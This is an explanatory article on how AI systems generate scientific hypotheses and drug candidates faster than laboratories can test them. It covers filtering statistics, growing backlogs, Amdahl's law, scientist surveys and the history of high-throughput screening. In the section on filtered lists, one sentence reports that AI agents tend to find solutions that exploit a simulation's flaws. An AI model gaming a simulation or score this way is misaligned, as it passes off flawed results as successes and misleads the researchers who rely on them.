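# When AI proposes more than laboratories can test: the pressure to skip experimental checks

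## Checking an AI proposal by experiment

AI systems now suggest drug molecules, materials and explanations for puzzling results faster than laboratories can test them. A program may list thousands of candidates in one run, while a laboratory can make and measure only a few hundred. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of one more hypothesis to fall towards zero while the cost of physical testing stays high, unless someone invests heavily in laboratories.

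In drug discovery, laboratories can often test only a small fraction of the candidates that a computer search finds. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, searched a catalogue of 13.2 billion molecules for ones that would block AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. About 50,000 scored above the cut-off. The team picked 303, a supplier managed to make 241, and 106 of those blocked the enzyme at least weakly. The search used docking, a simulation of how well each molecule fits the enzyme, rather than a trained AI model, but laboratories face the same limit when an AI model produces a long list.

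An oracle is an AI system that people use only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the idea as a way of limiting a superintelligent machine, which would act in the world only by answering questions. The term also fits a far less capable model that a chemist queries for molecules, since its list of molecules changes nothing until somebody acts on it.

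Each item on the list is a proposal, or candidate, which means it might be true or might work but no experiment has tested it yet. A physical check is an experiment on the real object that could show the proposal to be wrong. Gary Peltz of Stanford University ran one on five existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He had chosen two himself, and Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system that generates and ranks hypotheses, had suggested the other three. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of the AI's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show whether Peltz or the AI picks better, but before the experiment there were decent reasons to try all five.

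Checking an explanation can take much longer than testing a drug in a dish. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and within two days he had five ranked explanations. The first matched the unpublished answer that his laboratory had spent most of a decade working out. Google DeepMind presents this as years that the tool could have saved, and it surely could have saved some of them. But Penadés recognised the right answer because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A laboratory that had not done them would have had five plausible explanations and would still have needed to test them.

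### From a design to a confirmed result

An assay is a standard laboratory test that a team applies in the same way to many candidates, such as checking whether a compound at a fixed dose stops bacteria from growing. A candidate that passes a first assay is called a hit. It counts as confirmed once it passes a repeat test by a second method or team.

The second method matters because some errors repeat. If a compound interferes with the measurement itself, running the same assay again only reproduces the mistake. The 2025 review *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* recommends a confirming assay that works on a different principle. For example, if the first assay fixed the protein to a surface, the second should not. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Early Drug Discovery and Development Guidelines*, a standard reference from the US National Institutes of Health and the drug company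 Eli Lilly, defines a "hit" in one place as apparent activity in the first screen and in another as activity that has held up in a secondary assay. Because the term is used inconsistently, readers need to check which tests a reported hit has passed.

NG1, an experimental antibiotic against gonorrhoea, went through the whole sequence. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) started with a small chemical fragment, which two generative programs built up into about 7.5 million complete molecules. Another model, trained on laboratory results for 38,765 compounds, scored each molecule for likely activity against the bacterium. Other filters removed designs that looked toxic to human cells, hard to make or too close to known antibiotics. Just under a thousand remained, all still only computer files, and the team sent 80 of them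 to chemical suppliers for evaluation.

Chemists then tried to make 27 of the 80 and succeeded with two. The other 25 dropped out before any assay, for reasons unrelated to whether they would kill bacteria. NG2 did not work, but NG1 stopped the bacteria growing at half a microgram per millilitre, which made it a hit. A different experiment, which counted the bacteria still alive at intervals after treatment, confirmed this result.

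In further tests, it took 50 to 256 times the effective dose of NG1 to kill half the human cells in a culture. In infected mice, NG1 cut the number of bacteria to about a thousandth of that in mice given a placebo. NG1 is not yet a medicine. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* reports that a nonprofit, Phare Bio, is modifying the molecule to prepare it for more testing.

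The Assay Guidance Manual estimates typical times and costs for a whole project, using figures last updated in 2016 and based on a cancer drug. Setting up an assay and screening a library for active compounds takes about 12 months and $472,500. Confirming the hits takes longer and costs more, at about 18 months and $522,000. Developing a chemical lead, which is a stable, drug-like molecule with some early evidence that it works in animals, takes another 12 to 18 months and $353,300. Teams overlap these stages to save time, and the manual warns that projects for other diseases may cost much more or less. The trials in people that follow can take a decade, and Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market.

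### How much of a filtered list is correct

Because tests are this expensive, labs first filter the proposals by computer. A good score from the filter is easy to mistake for an experimental result. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter proposals but not to replace experiments, partly because simulations are crude and partly because AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's flaws. Docking has a version of this problem. In the experience of Mailhot and colleagues, artifacts start to appear among the molecules that score in the top one in a million, which are the ones a lab that trusted the scores would buy first.

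The useful number for a filter is its positive predictive value: of the proposals that pass, the share that are in fact correct. Alberca, Chuguransky and colleagues (2019), in *In silico Guided Drug Repurposing*, used the standard formula to plan a computer search for malaria drugs:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

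Sensitivity is the share of correct proposals that the filter passes. Specificity is the share of wrong proposals that it rejects. The base rate is the share of all proposals that are correct.

Suppose an AI produces 100,000 proposals, of which 1,000 (1%) are correct. A computer filter passes 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, or 800 correct proposals and 4,950 wrong ones. About 14% of the 5,750 proposals that pass are correct. A laboratory that tests 500 a year would need eleven and a half years to test them all.

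The filter in this example is not a bad one. Without it, the laboratory would find about five correct proposals a year, and with it about 70. The trouble is that wrong proposals outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the wrong ones swamps the list. If the filter passed 1% of them instead of 5%, the positive predictive value would rise to 45% and the queue would shrink to three and a half years. The base rate matters just as much:

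| Base rate | Correct proposals passed | Wrong proposals passed | Positive predictive value | Years to test all, at 500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 10 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 11.5 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 25 |

In practice, nobody knows the base rate of active compounds beforehand. Alberca and colleagues assumed it was between 0.1% and 1%, and set their cut-off so that at least 20% of the selected compounds would be active if the base rate was 1%. They bought four of the selected compounds and two worked, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample.

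The formula also applies to laboratory assays. In *A Hybrid Experimental and in silico Platform for ITPK1 Chemical Probe Discovery*, Yasgar, Jain and colleagues (2026) screened 9,856 compounds for ones that block ITPK1, a human enzyme with links to cancer. The assay produced 48 hits, of which 18 held up when retested at more doses. If the retest was right, the assay had wrongly flagged only about 3 in every 1,000 inactive compounds. But fewer than 2 in 1,000 compounds were active, so most of the hits were false. Hits hold up better when more of the tested compounds are active. *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics* (2026) reports tests of 45 AI-designed molecules or close relatives. Of these, 20 had the desired effect on cells, and 18 of the 20 held up across doses.

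Yasgar and colleagues also tried computer filters on a larger library of 120,000 compounds. A machine-learning model flagged 1,266. The team tested 124 compounds that ranked highly in both this model and a second one, and 64 of them (52%) were active, against about 1% in the ordinary screens. A docking search of the same library produced 128 selections that seemed just as ready to test, but only 3 worked. Of the 64 active compounds, three were potent enough to meet the team's own criteria, and one of those clearly spared the enzyme's closest relative. Any statement that some percentage of an AI's proposals are correct should therefore specify the standard used to judge them.

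### Four responses to a queue

An organization that has 5,750 filtered proposals but can run only 500 tests a year can act on proposals without testing them. In the example, it would be wrong about 86 times in 100. The harm depends on the action. Ordering a cheap chemical because of a wrong proposal wastes a little money, while giving patients a drug because of one may injure them.

The laboratory can test a sample. If it picks 500 proposals at random, it should find about 70 correct ones in the first year, and it will also have a fair idea of what the other 5,250 are like. If it picks the 500 most promising, it will probably find more correct ones but learn less about the rest.

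A laboratory can automate the tests, but clearing the list within a year would take eleven or twelve times the present capacity, and robots do not speed up everything. Google DeepMind, which is itself investing in automated laboratories, concedes that they suit only some fields, are expensive to build and cannot make cells grow faster.

Another option is to use no proposal until the laboratory has tested it. This keeps wrong proposals out of use, but it also leaves about 730 correct ones unused after the first year, and the AI will almost certainly have produced more by then.

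Most organizations will mix these. Nearly all of them triage, choosing which proposals to test when they cannot test all of them. Triage alone does not skip a check. Mailhot and colleagues left more than 49,000 high-scoring molecules untested but skipped no checks, because they did not claim that those molecules work. An organization skips a check when it treats untested proposals as tested. Suppose the laboratory in the example tests its 500 best-scoring proposals and finds 200 correct, a rate of 40%. A manager who then releases the other 5,250 that passed the filter as "40% validated" has skipped a check on each of them and overstated the success rate, since only 600 of them, about 11%, are correct. Listing the 94,250 proposals that the filter rejected as failures in a database is the same mistake, since nobody tested them, and 200 of them are correct.

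Laboratories short of resources can also run a lighter check, as long as they keep track of how limited it was. Yasgar and colleagues tested one library of 6,995 compounds at a single dose "due to resource limitations", though they had tested other libraries at several. They adjusted their selection rule accordingly and retested the 90 compounds that passed, this time at a range of doses. The retest confirmed 59 of them, and the other 31 were not counted as successes.

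### Why mathematics differs

Cory-Wright notes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no single procedure can check proposals in every field, since biology may need laboratory tests and medicine may need clinical trials. Mathematics differs because a computer can check a proposal as well as produce it. An AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then verifies every step, which mostly eliminates the queue for checking. In the formula, a checker that rejects every faulty proof has a specificity of 100%, so every proof that passes is correct, however rare correct proofs are among the attempts.

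People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask, and then understand the answer. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as results arrive faster than mathematicians can review them. But mathematicians can rely on a formally verified theorem before they have read its proof, while chemists have to make and measure a high-scoring catalyst before they can rely on it.

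## Verification throughput and the backlog of untested proposals

Verification throughput is the number of proposals that a laboratory can check to a stated standard in a given time. The number means little without the standard, because a laboratory's speed depends heavily on how much proof is required. The laboratory in the earlier example has a throughput of 500 a year for a first assay. Suppose its throughput is 25 a year for a confirmed hit, limited by staff, and one every four years for a clinical result, limited by money.

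When a laboratory speeds up one stage, work piles up at the next. About 14% of the filtered proposals in the example are correct, so 500 first assays a year should produce about 70 hits if the assay makes no mistakes. The laboratory confirms 25 of them and the other 45 wait. If it buys a robot and doubles its first assays to 1,000 a year, it will have about 140 hits, and 115 will wait. The laboratory could accurately report that its throughput had doubled, even though it would still confirm only 25 compounds a year.

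Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is only partly informative. A laboratory may therefore need several tests to settle one proposal. If it needs three, it can settle about 167 proposals with 500 tests. That total includes proposals found to be wrong, since the laboratory has checked those too.

### How a backlog grows

The backlog consists of the proposals that somebody has judged worth testing and nobody has tested. It grows whenever proposals arrive faster than the laboratory can test them:

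backlog after t years = starting backlog + (arrivals per year − tests per year) × t

Suppose the AI in the example produces 100,000 proposals a year, 5,750 of which pass the filter, while the laboratory still runs 500 first assays a year.

| End of year | Passed the filter so far | Tested so far | Backlog | Years to clear it if the AI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,750 | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
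| 2 | 11,500 | 1,000 | 10,500 | 21 |
| 5 | 28,750 | 2,500 | 26,250 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 57,500 | 5,000 | 52,500 | 105 |

If the laboratory picks proposals from the list at random, it has found about 350 correct ones by the end of the fifth year. About 3,650 more correct proposals remain in the backlog, and nobody can tell them apart from the 22,600 wrong ones.

Doubling the laboratory's capacity to 1,000 tests a year only slightly slows the backlog's growth, from 5,250 proposals a year to 4,750, but it doubles the number of correct proposals the laboratory finds, to about 140 a year. If the AI's output doubles instead, the backlog grows by 11,000 a year, and a laboratory that picks proposals at random still finds 70 correct ones. A laboratory's performance therefore can't be judged by the growth of its backlog or the number of proposals it receives.

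The size of the backlog also depends on how strictly proposals are filtered before testing. If the filter passed 1% of wrong proposals instead of 5%, only 1,790 proposals a year would reach the laboratory. The backlog would grow by 1,290 a year, and the same 500 tests would find about 223 correct proposals, which is an improvement. A manager could shorten the list much more easily by deleting the oldest 5,000 entries, but then nobody would learn whether those proposals were correct.

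### Amdahl's law

The backlog concerns many proposals at once. A related limit applies to a single project, and engineers know it as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If p is the share of a project's time that one step takes, and a new tool makes that step s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Suppose AI makes a fifth of a project 100 times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25, so a project that used to take five years now takes about four. Making the AI a thousand times faster still would save only a few more days, because the other four-fifths of the project would take as long as before.

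Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies Amdahl's law to biomedical research. If reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, then doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The 5% is illustrative rather than measured, and the result depends heavily on it. If AI made half of the project 100 times faster, the whole project would go about twice as fast. If it did the same for nine-tenths of the project, the whole would go about nine times as fast. A tenfold gain requires AI to speed up more than nine-tenths of the work.

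Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that share for science as a whole. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. This fits the idea that AI mostly speeds up desk work, but message counts are a poor guide to how much of a project's timeline each task takes.

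The law also assumes that the steps run one after another and that the project still needs all of them, but neither has to be true. A chemist can start making the first molecules while the AI is still designing the rest. And a team that usually needs seven rounds of design and testing before something works might need only two with better designs. AI would then have shortened the laboratory work, which is the slow part of the project, without making any single experiment faster.

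### Which delays money can shorten

Experiments are slow partly because researchers have to wait. Blekhman lists queues for shared instruments, delivery times for reagents, ethics approvals, and legal negotiations between universities over data and materials. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if the application succeeds. More staff and equipment would shorten most of these waits, and simpler rules would shorten several for very little money.

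Blekhman recounts that Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform. To get the time down, the company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The claim is the company's own, and 24 hours is the time needed to get some data, not to confirm that a drug works. Still, most of the changes were to ordinary laboratory organisation, and other laboratories could copy them if they could afford to.

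Spending more does not guarantee cheaper tests. Tomašev and colleagues contrast the cost of reading a human genome, which has fallen by several orders of magnitude, with the inflation-adjusted cost of each approved drug, which has roughly doubled every nine years. Economists and chemists call this second trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). It continued despite decades of better computer-aided design and faster screening, and rising clinical trial costs are a major reason. An AI that makes the early steps even cheaper would not lower those trial costs.

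Other delays come from the thing being tested. Human cells divide at their own rate, and some chemical reactions need days. A laboratory with more money can raise its throughput by buying more incubators and growing more cultures at once, but each culture takes as long as before. A hospital that runs ten five-year clinical trials side by side finishes two a year on average. If it runs twenty, it finishes four a year, but each trial still takes five years. Plant breeders testing whether a new crop survives drought can plant more fields, but they have to wait for the growing season, and probably for several seasons in different climates.

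For some proposals, even running more tests side by side is difficult. Clinical trials need volunteers, who are already hard to recruit. Tomašev and colleagues expect recruitment to get harder if AI becomes good at designing treatments for narrow groups of patients, because each trial will have fewer eligible people to draw on. Doctors are also allowed to assign patients to treatments at random only when experts are genuinely unsure which treatment is better, so a hospital cannot run trials as freely as a software company tests two versions of a web page. In particle physics, experiments to test new theories have to share time at a few enormous facilities such as the Large Hadron Collider. Full-scale tests of climate interventions are hard to run side by side because they would all affect the same planet.

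Robots help with some of the testing. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built AI systems that plan research, says the experiments robots can do are still mostly in chemistry, and work with animals is much harder to automate. He was speaking to Peter Hall of *Scientific American* for the article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

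### What scientists say about their own backlogs

The most direct evidence that backlogs are growing comes from a survey of 637 active scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, reported by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*. This September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also examined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models and compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models.

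About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, adds that 24% named physical experiments and data collection as their biggest constraint, the most common answer. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was 30%. These numbers support the idea of a testing shortage, but about three-quarters of the scientists named something else as their biggest constraint.

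THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of the respondents use AI every day and about three-quarters said it saves them time. Those who reported a net saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average. Of the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is over an hour and three-quarters for somebody who saves seven hours.

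What counts as checking varies a lot by field, as Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, discusses in an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. In mathematics or computer science, checking means going through a proof or some code. In the health and life sciences, it can mean running an experiment, and scientists in those fields reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Even fields that can test everything on a computer may run short of computing power or good data. Because the survey counts both an hour of reading code and an hour of growing cells as checking, the 46% figure is a poor measure of how much laboratory work AI has created.

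AI may also have raised throughput a little. Sina reports that scientists put about a fifth of their saved time into running experiments and collecting data, which would be roughly 1.4 hours a week. In many fields they already spend nearly eight hours a week on this work. If the people who save time are typical of their fields, the extra hours would increase their time for experiments by about a sixth.

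Amdahl's law should be applied to a project's elapsed time, and working hours are a bad guide to that. Eight hours is only a fifth of a 40-hour week, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI could make science several times faster by speeding up the other four-fifths. A biologist may spend ten minutes feeding cells that then take three weeks to grow, and the project has to wait the three weeks.

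The survey has several limitations. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which Hall notes may have reached too many frequent users of AI. The scientists described their own backlogs from memory, and those who said their backlog had grown could have meant by two hypotheses or by two hundred.

The survey also did not measure whether the untested hypotheses are any good. Codreanu told Gamble that he suspects most are plausible enough to be worth investigating, since a scientist put them on the list. That is a reasonable guess, but how much the backlog matters depends on how many of the hypotheses are correct. It is a serious loss if one in three is correct, but may deserve to stay untested if only one in a thousand is.

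The survey also cannot show that AI caused the growth. Blekhman mentions cuts to the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. A laboratory's backlog will grow when it loses a technician, even if nobody there uses AI.

Fifteen of the study's 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the finding that AI saves scientists seven hours a week. The finding about backlogs is less favorable to AI, so there is less reason to suspect bias, although Google DeepMind also invests in automated laboratories and has argued for more public spending on them.

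Liao and colleagues offer a partial cross-check from OpenAI, another seller of AI, by counting scientists' follow-up requests instead of relying on their recollections. On average, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This supports the claim that checking AI output takes real effort, but the count excludes checks made outside the chat, including all physical ones.

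Together, these findings are decent evidence that many scientists who use AI feel short of testing capacity, but they don't indicate how many correct proposals are going untested.

### Would better proposals solve the problem?

In a July 2026 essay based on interviews with ten of its own researchers and engineers, Google DeepMind argued that AI agents have made ideas plentiful and easy to produce but have not made them easier to test, and that this gap is widening in most disciplines. Many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities they need, and the company predicted that more ideas would make this worse.

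The essay, the survey and the paper by Tomašev and colleagues should not count as three independent opinions. The essay's acknowledgements list Tomašev, as well as Juan Mateos-Garcia, who co-led the survey, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh is an author of both the survey and Tomašev's paper. But people outside Google, including Blekhman and Cory-Wright, have come to similar conclusions. Cory-Wright, writing for Imperial College London, adds that peer review also cannot easily expand to match the number of AI-generated ideas.

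Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences takes the opposing view that intelligence, not throughput, limits major discoveries. He holds it even though Lila is investing in automated laboratories. If he is right, a laboratory with a long backlog should work on getting better proposals before it buys more machines.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point. The number of correct proposals a laboratory finds in a year is the number it tests multiplied by the share that are correct. In the example, 14% are correct, so the laboratory needs about seven tests for each success and finds 70 a year. With the better filter, it needs just over two tests for each success and finds 223. If every proposal were correct, it would find 500, and could confirm more only by running more tests. Better proposals can therefore raise this laboratory's output about sevenfold, which is probably more than it could achieve by buying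 equipment.

How much further better proposals could reduce testing depends on the standard of proof. In the search for ITPK1 blockers by Yasgar and colleagues, machine-learning models cut the number of tests per active compound by a factor of about fifty, to roughly two. Even perfect proposals could only reduce that number by about half. But only one of the 124 compounds tested clearly met all the team's requirements, so at this stricter standard better proposals could still reduce the number of tests more than a hundredfold, which makes Beam's argument look much stronger.

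His argument is also about major discoveries, which a count of successes does not distinguish from minor ones. A laboratory could test ten times as many variants of a known antibiotic and never find a new kind, because nobody had proposed one. So far, though, the AI that scientists use does not clearly push them toward new ideas of this kind. More than 60% of the scientists in the survey said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. But nearly half said it encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and according to Sina fewer than 30% said it had made them more willing to take on risky and unfamiliar problems.

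Intelligence can also reduce the number of tests needed by improving the choice of experiments. When only one of several explanations can be right, a single experiment may rule out many of them. Ideally, each experiment eliminates half of the remaining explanations, so ten experiments are enough to pick one out of 1,024. This does not apply to a list of 1,024 candidate drugs, because any number of them might work, and testing one usually reveals little about the others unless they are chemically similar.

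Some AI predictions can be used without testing each one. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, and researchers often rely on the high-confidence parts without measuring the protein themselves. They can do this because others have compared a great many AlphaFold predictions with measured structures, which shows how reliable the scores are. Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to get equally reliable confidence scores for more open-ended scientific reasoning. Even when a predicted shape is correct, somebody still has to make a new protein and test it in a living system to find out what it does.

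A new medicine almost always needs a clinical trial, even if the AI that proposed it is very reliable. Suppose that one in ten drugs entering a five-year trial turns out to work. An AI that proposed only working drugs would make nine out of ten trials unnecessary, but doctors would have to run the first five-year trials to learn that it was so much better than the old methods. Codreanu expects clinical testing, replication and expert judgement to remain necessary in the short and medium term even if models become very good. After enough successes, regulators might accept shorter trials for the AI's later proposals, but the evidence for doing so would have to come from the earlier, slower trials.

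## How drug screening handled a flood of candidates

Drug companies faced an earlier version of this problem in the 1990s. New methods let chemists make compounds far faster than anyone could test them by hand, so the companies automated the first test. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) cite an estimate that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Decades later, few of those molecules have become medicines.

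### Split-and-pool synthesis

Chemists traditionally made one compound at a time. Combinatorial chemistry makes many together by joining small building blocks in every possible combination. The Hungarian chemist Árpád Furka invented its most productive form, split-and-pool synthesis. In *Combinatorial technology revitalized by DNA‐encoding* (2021), Furka traces the idea to a document he had notarised in 1982.

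A chemist starts with three building blocks, A, B and C, and a flask of tiny beads on which molecules can grow. The chemist splits the beads among three vessels, attaches A in one, B in another and C in the last, then pools the beads, mixes them and splits them into three again. Each vessel now holds beads carrying A, B or C, so attaching a different block in each vessel gives nine different compounds, and a third round gives 27.

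| Rounds | Reactions with 3 blocks | Compounds | Reactions with 20 blocks | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 400 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 60 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 243 | 100 | 3,200,000 |

Proteins use 20 standard amino acids, so a hundred reactions are enough to make every possible chain of five. Chemists call such collections libraries, and real ones can be much larger. One library in *Novel Nucleic Acid Binding Small Molecules Discovered Using DNA-Encoded Chemistry* used 1,024 building blocks in the first round, 85 in the second and 2,500 in the third, so 3,609 building-block reactions produced 217.6 million compounds.

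The drawback is that the chemist ends up with a mixture. Each bead carries copies of only one compound, because it went into only one vessel per round, but nothing on the bead shows which compound it is. If a mixture of 27 compounds stops bacteria from growing, somebody has to find out which one did it. One way is to test the three final vessels before pooling them. If only the vessel that received B last is active, the compound ends in B, and the chemist can make smaller mixtures to find the middle block and then the first. This takes nine tests instead of 27, but it can mislead if several weak compounds add up to one strong effect. Furka says the difficulty of identifying the active compounds is one reason the method did not produce the new drugs people expected.

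### Testing thousands of compounds at once

High-throughput screening uses machines to run the same assay on thousands to millions of compounds. A plastic plate holds rows of tiny wells, and each well usually gets a different compound. Robots add the enzyme or cells, and a detector reads each well, often by measuring light. A common plate has 96 wells, but some must hold controls, which are samples whose results the laboratory already knows. *A novel pan-fungal screening platform for antifungal drug discovery* describes plates with six to eight positive and six to eight negative controls, which leaves room for 80 to 84 compounds.

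A library of 68,928 compounds fills 862 plates at 80 compounds a plate. A plate with 1,536 wells, also in common use, would cut that to 54 if the same share of wells went to controls. Its smaller wells also need less material. In tests for *Novel inhibitors that target bacterial virulence identified via HTS against intra-macrophage survival*, each well of such a plate received five microlitres of bacterial culture, perhaps a tenth of a drop.

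Scannell and Bosley quote an estimate that the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell about tenfold after the mid-1990s. Drug companies therefore built the capacity to run the first test on a very large number of candidates, which is much of what people now propose for AI-generated candidates.

### Judging the assay before the results

A laboratory that plans to run 70,000 tests needs to know first whether the assay can tell an active compound from an inactive one. The usual measure is the Z′-factor ("Z-prime"), which builds on a 1999 paper by Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg. *Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening by in situ monitoring* gives the formula, which in words is:

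Z′ = 1 − 3 × (standard deviation of positive controls + standard deviation of negative controls) ÷ (difference between their means)

Suppose an enzyme's activity produces light. Wells without an inhibitor average 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of 50. Wells with a known inhibitor average 200, with a standard deviation of 30. Then Z′ = 1 − 3 × (50 + 30) ÷ (1,000 − 200) = 0.70.

Almost all the uninhibited wells should read above 850, which is three standard deviations below their mean, and almost all the inhibited wells should read below 290. The gap between 290 and 850 covers 70% of the distance between the two means, so Z′ is 0.70. If sloppy pipetting doubled both standard deviations, Z′ would fall to 0.40. By convention, an assay with a Z′ above 0.5 is excellent, one between 0 and 0.5 is acceptable, and one below 0 is unusable because the two ranges of readings overlap.

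The convention is only a guide. ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics*, from a screening facility at Harvard, warns that real screens rarely match the quality of pilot runs with controls, and that assays on living cells often score lower than those on purified proteins. The facility's screens that switch off genes often scored below 0.5 even under the best conditions but still produced useful results.

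A high Z′ also doesn't guarantee that the hits are real. The laboratory calculates it from the controls, whose chemistry it understands, but compounds in the library may disturb the measurement in ways that the controls don't.

### From a first hit to a confirmed one

The first screen usually tests each compound once, at one dose. *Development of a High Throughput Screen for the Identification of Inhibitors* describes a search for compounds that block an enzyme of the gonorrhoea bacterium. The assay separated positive from negative controls very well (Z′ = 0.82). The team tested 68,928 compounds and found 423 hits (0.6%).

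Some false hits are inevitable at this scale. A hit in this screen had to differ from the controls by at least three standard deviations. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, about one inactive compound in 740 will do so by chance, or about 93 in a library of this size. The team also required a hit to reduce the enzyme's activity by at least 20%, which should have removed some of them. Repeating the test removes nearly all the rest, because there is only about a one in eight chance that even one of the 93 would pass again by luck.

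The laboratory next measures a dose-response curve for each surviving hit. It tests the compound at a series of concentrations, often halving the dose each time, and checks whether the effect fades smoothly as the dose falls. The concentration that produces half the maximum effect, called the IC50 for an inhibitor, is the standard measure of potency.

Retesting can remove many hits. In *Novel scaffolds for inhibition of Cruzipain identified from high-throughput screening*, 15 compounds had appeared to block cruzipain, an enzyme of the parasite that causes Chagas disease. When retested at a similar dose, six blocked the enzyme as before, five no longer did, and four made it more active. The team had doubled the amount of enzyme between the tests, but that can hardly explain why some compounds increased its activity. Fifteen compounds is a small set, but Yasgar and colleagues also lost more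 than a third of their first hits on retesting.

The sequence ends with an assay that works differently, to catch compounds that interfere with the measurement. These often pass the dose-response test too, because a larger dose interferes more. *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* gives an example from a search for compounds that block the proteasome, the machinery a cell uses to break down proteins, in the same Chagas parasite. In the team's assay, a working proteasome released a substance that luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, turned into light. Compounds that blocked the proteasome reduced the light, but so did compounds that blocked luciferase. The team found this problem by testing a set of compounds known to interfere with assays. They then built a counter-screen, an extra assay to detect compounds that acted on the light-producing reaction,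 and screened 18,098 compounds with the original assay.

Scannell and Bosley explain that a counter-screen helps so much because a second test adds the most information when its errors are largely unrelated to those of the first. If the second test agrees closely with the first but only weakly with the truth, adding it can lower the share of selected compounds that work.

### Compounds that imitate a hit

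Chemists use the term "nuisance compounds" for compounds that regularly give false hits. According to *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity*, these compounds typically dominate a set of screening hits.

Some candidate compounds clump together in water, and the clumps can trap enzymes. A little detergent breaks up many of them, so an effect that disappears with detergent was probably not real. Clumping depends heavily on the concentration and the liquid, and even successful medicines clump at high concentrations. *Evaluating Known Zika Virus NS2B-NS3 Protease Inhibitor Scaffolds* therefore recommends testing for clumping by experiment, even though computer models predict it reasonably well. The compounds in that study were related to published leads against a Zika virus enzyme, and their apparent effect came from clumping.

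Other compounds glow or absorb light at the wavelength the detector reads. Others react chemically with almost any protein, or bind the metal atoms that some enzymes need. Occasionally the compound is inactive and the activity comes from an impurity in the sample.

In 2010 the chemists Jonathan Baell and Georgina Holloway published a list of molecular fragments that kept appearing among screening hits regardless of the target. They called compounds with these fragments pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS, and a computer can search a library for them in moments. *A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* describes a search for compounds that block a fungal enzyme. A PAINS filter flagged 6% of the roughly 225,700 compounds tested and 24% of the 1,587 that appeared active, so a flagged compound was about five times as likely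 as an unflagged one to look active.

The filter is useful for triage but cannot confirm or rule out a hit. It did not flag about three-quarters of the apparent hits in that screen, and many of those could still have been false. Some flagged compounds are good drugs. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* reports that 12 drugs on the list of essential medicines, about 3%, contain PAINS fragments, so a company that automatically deleted every flagged compound would have deleted them. In the Shigella study that used the 1,536-well plates, the filter flagged one of the 44 final hits, and the team kept it.

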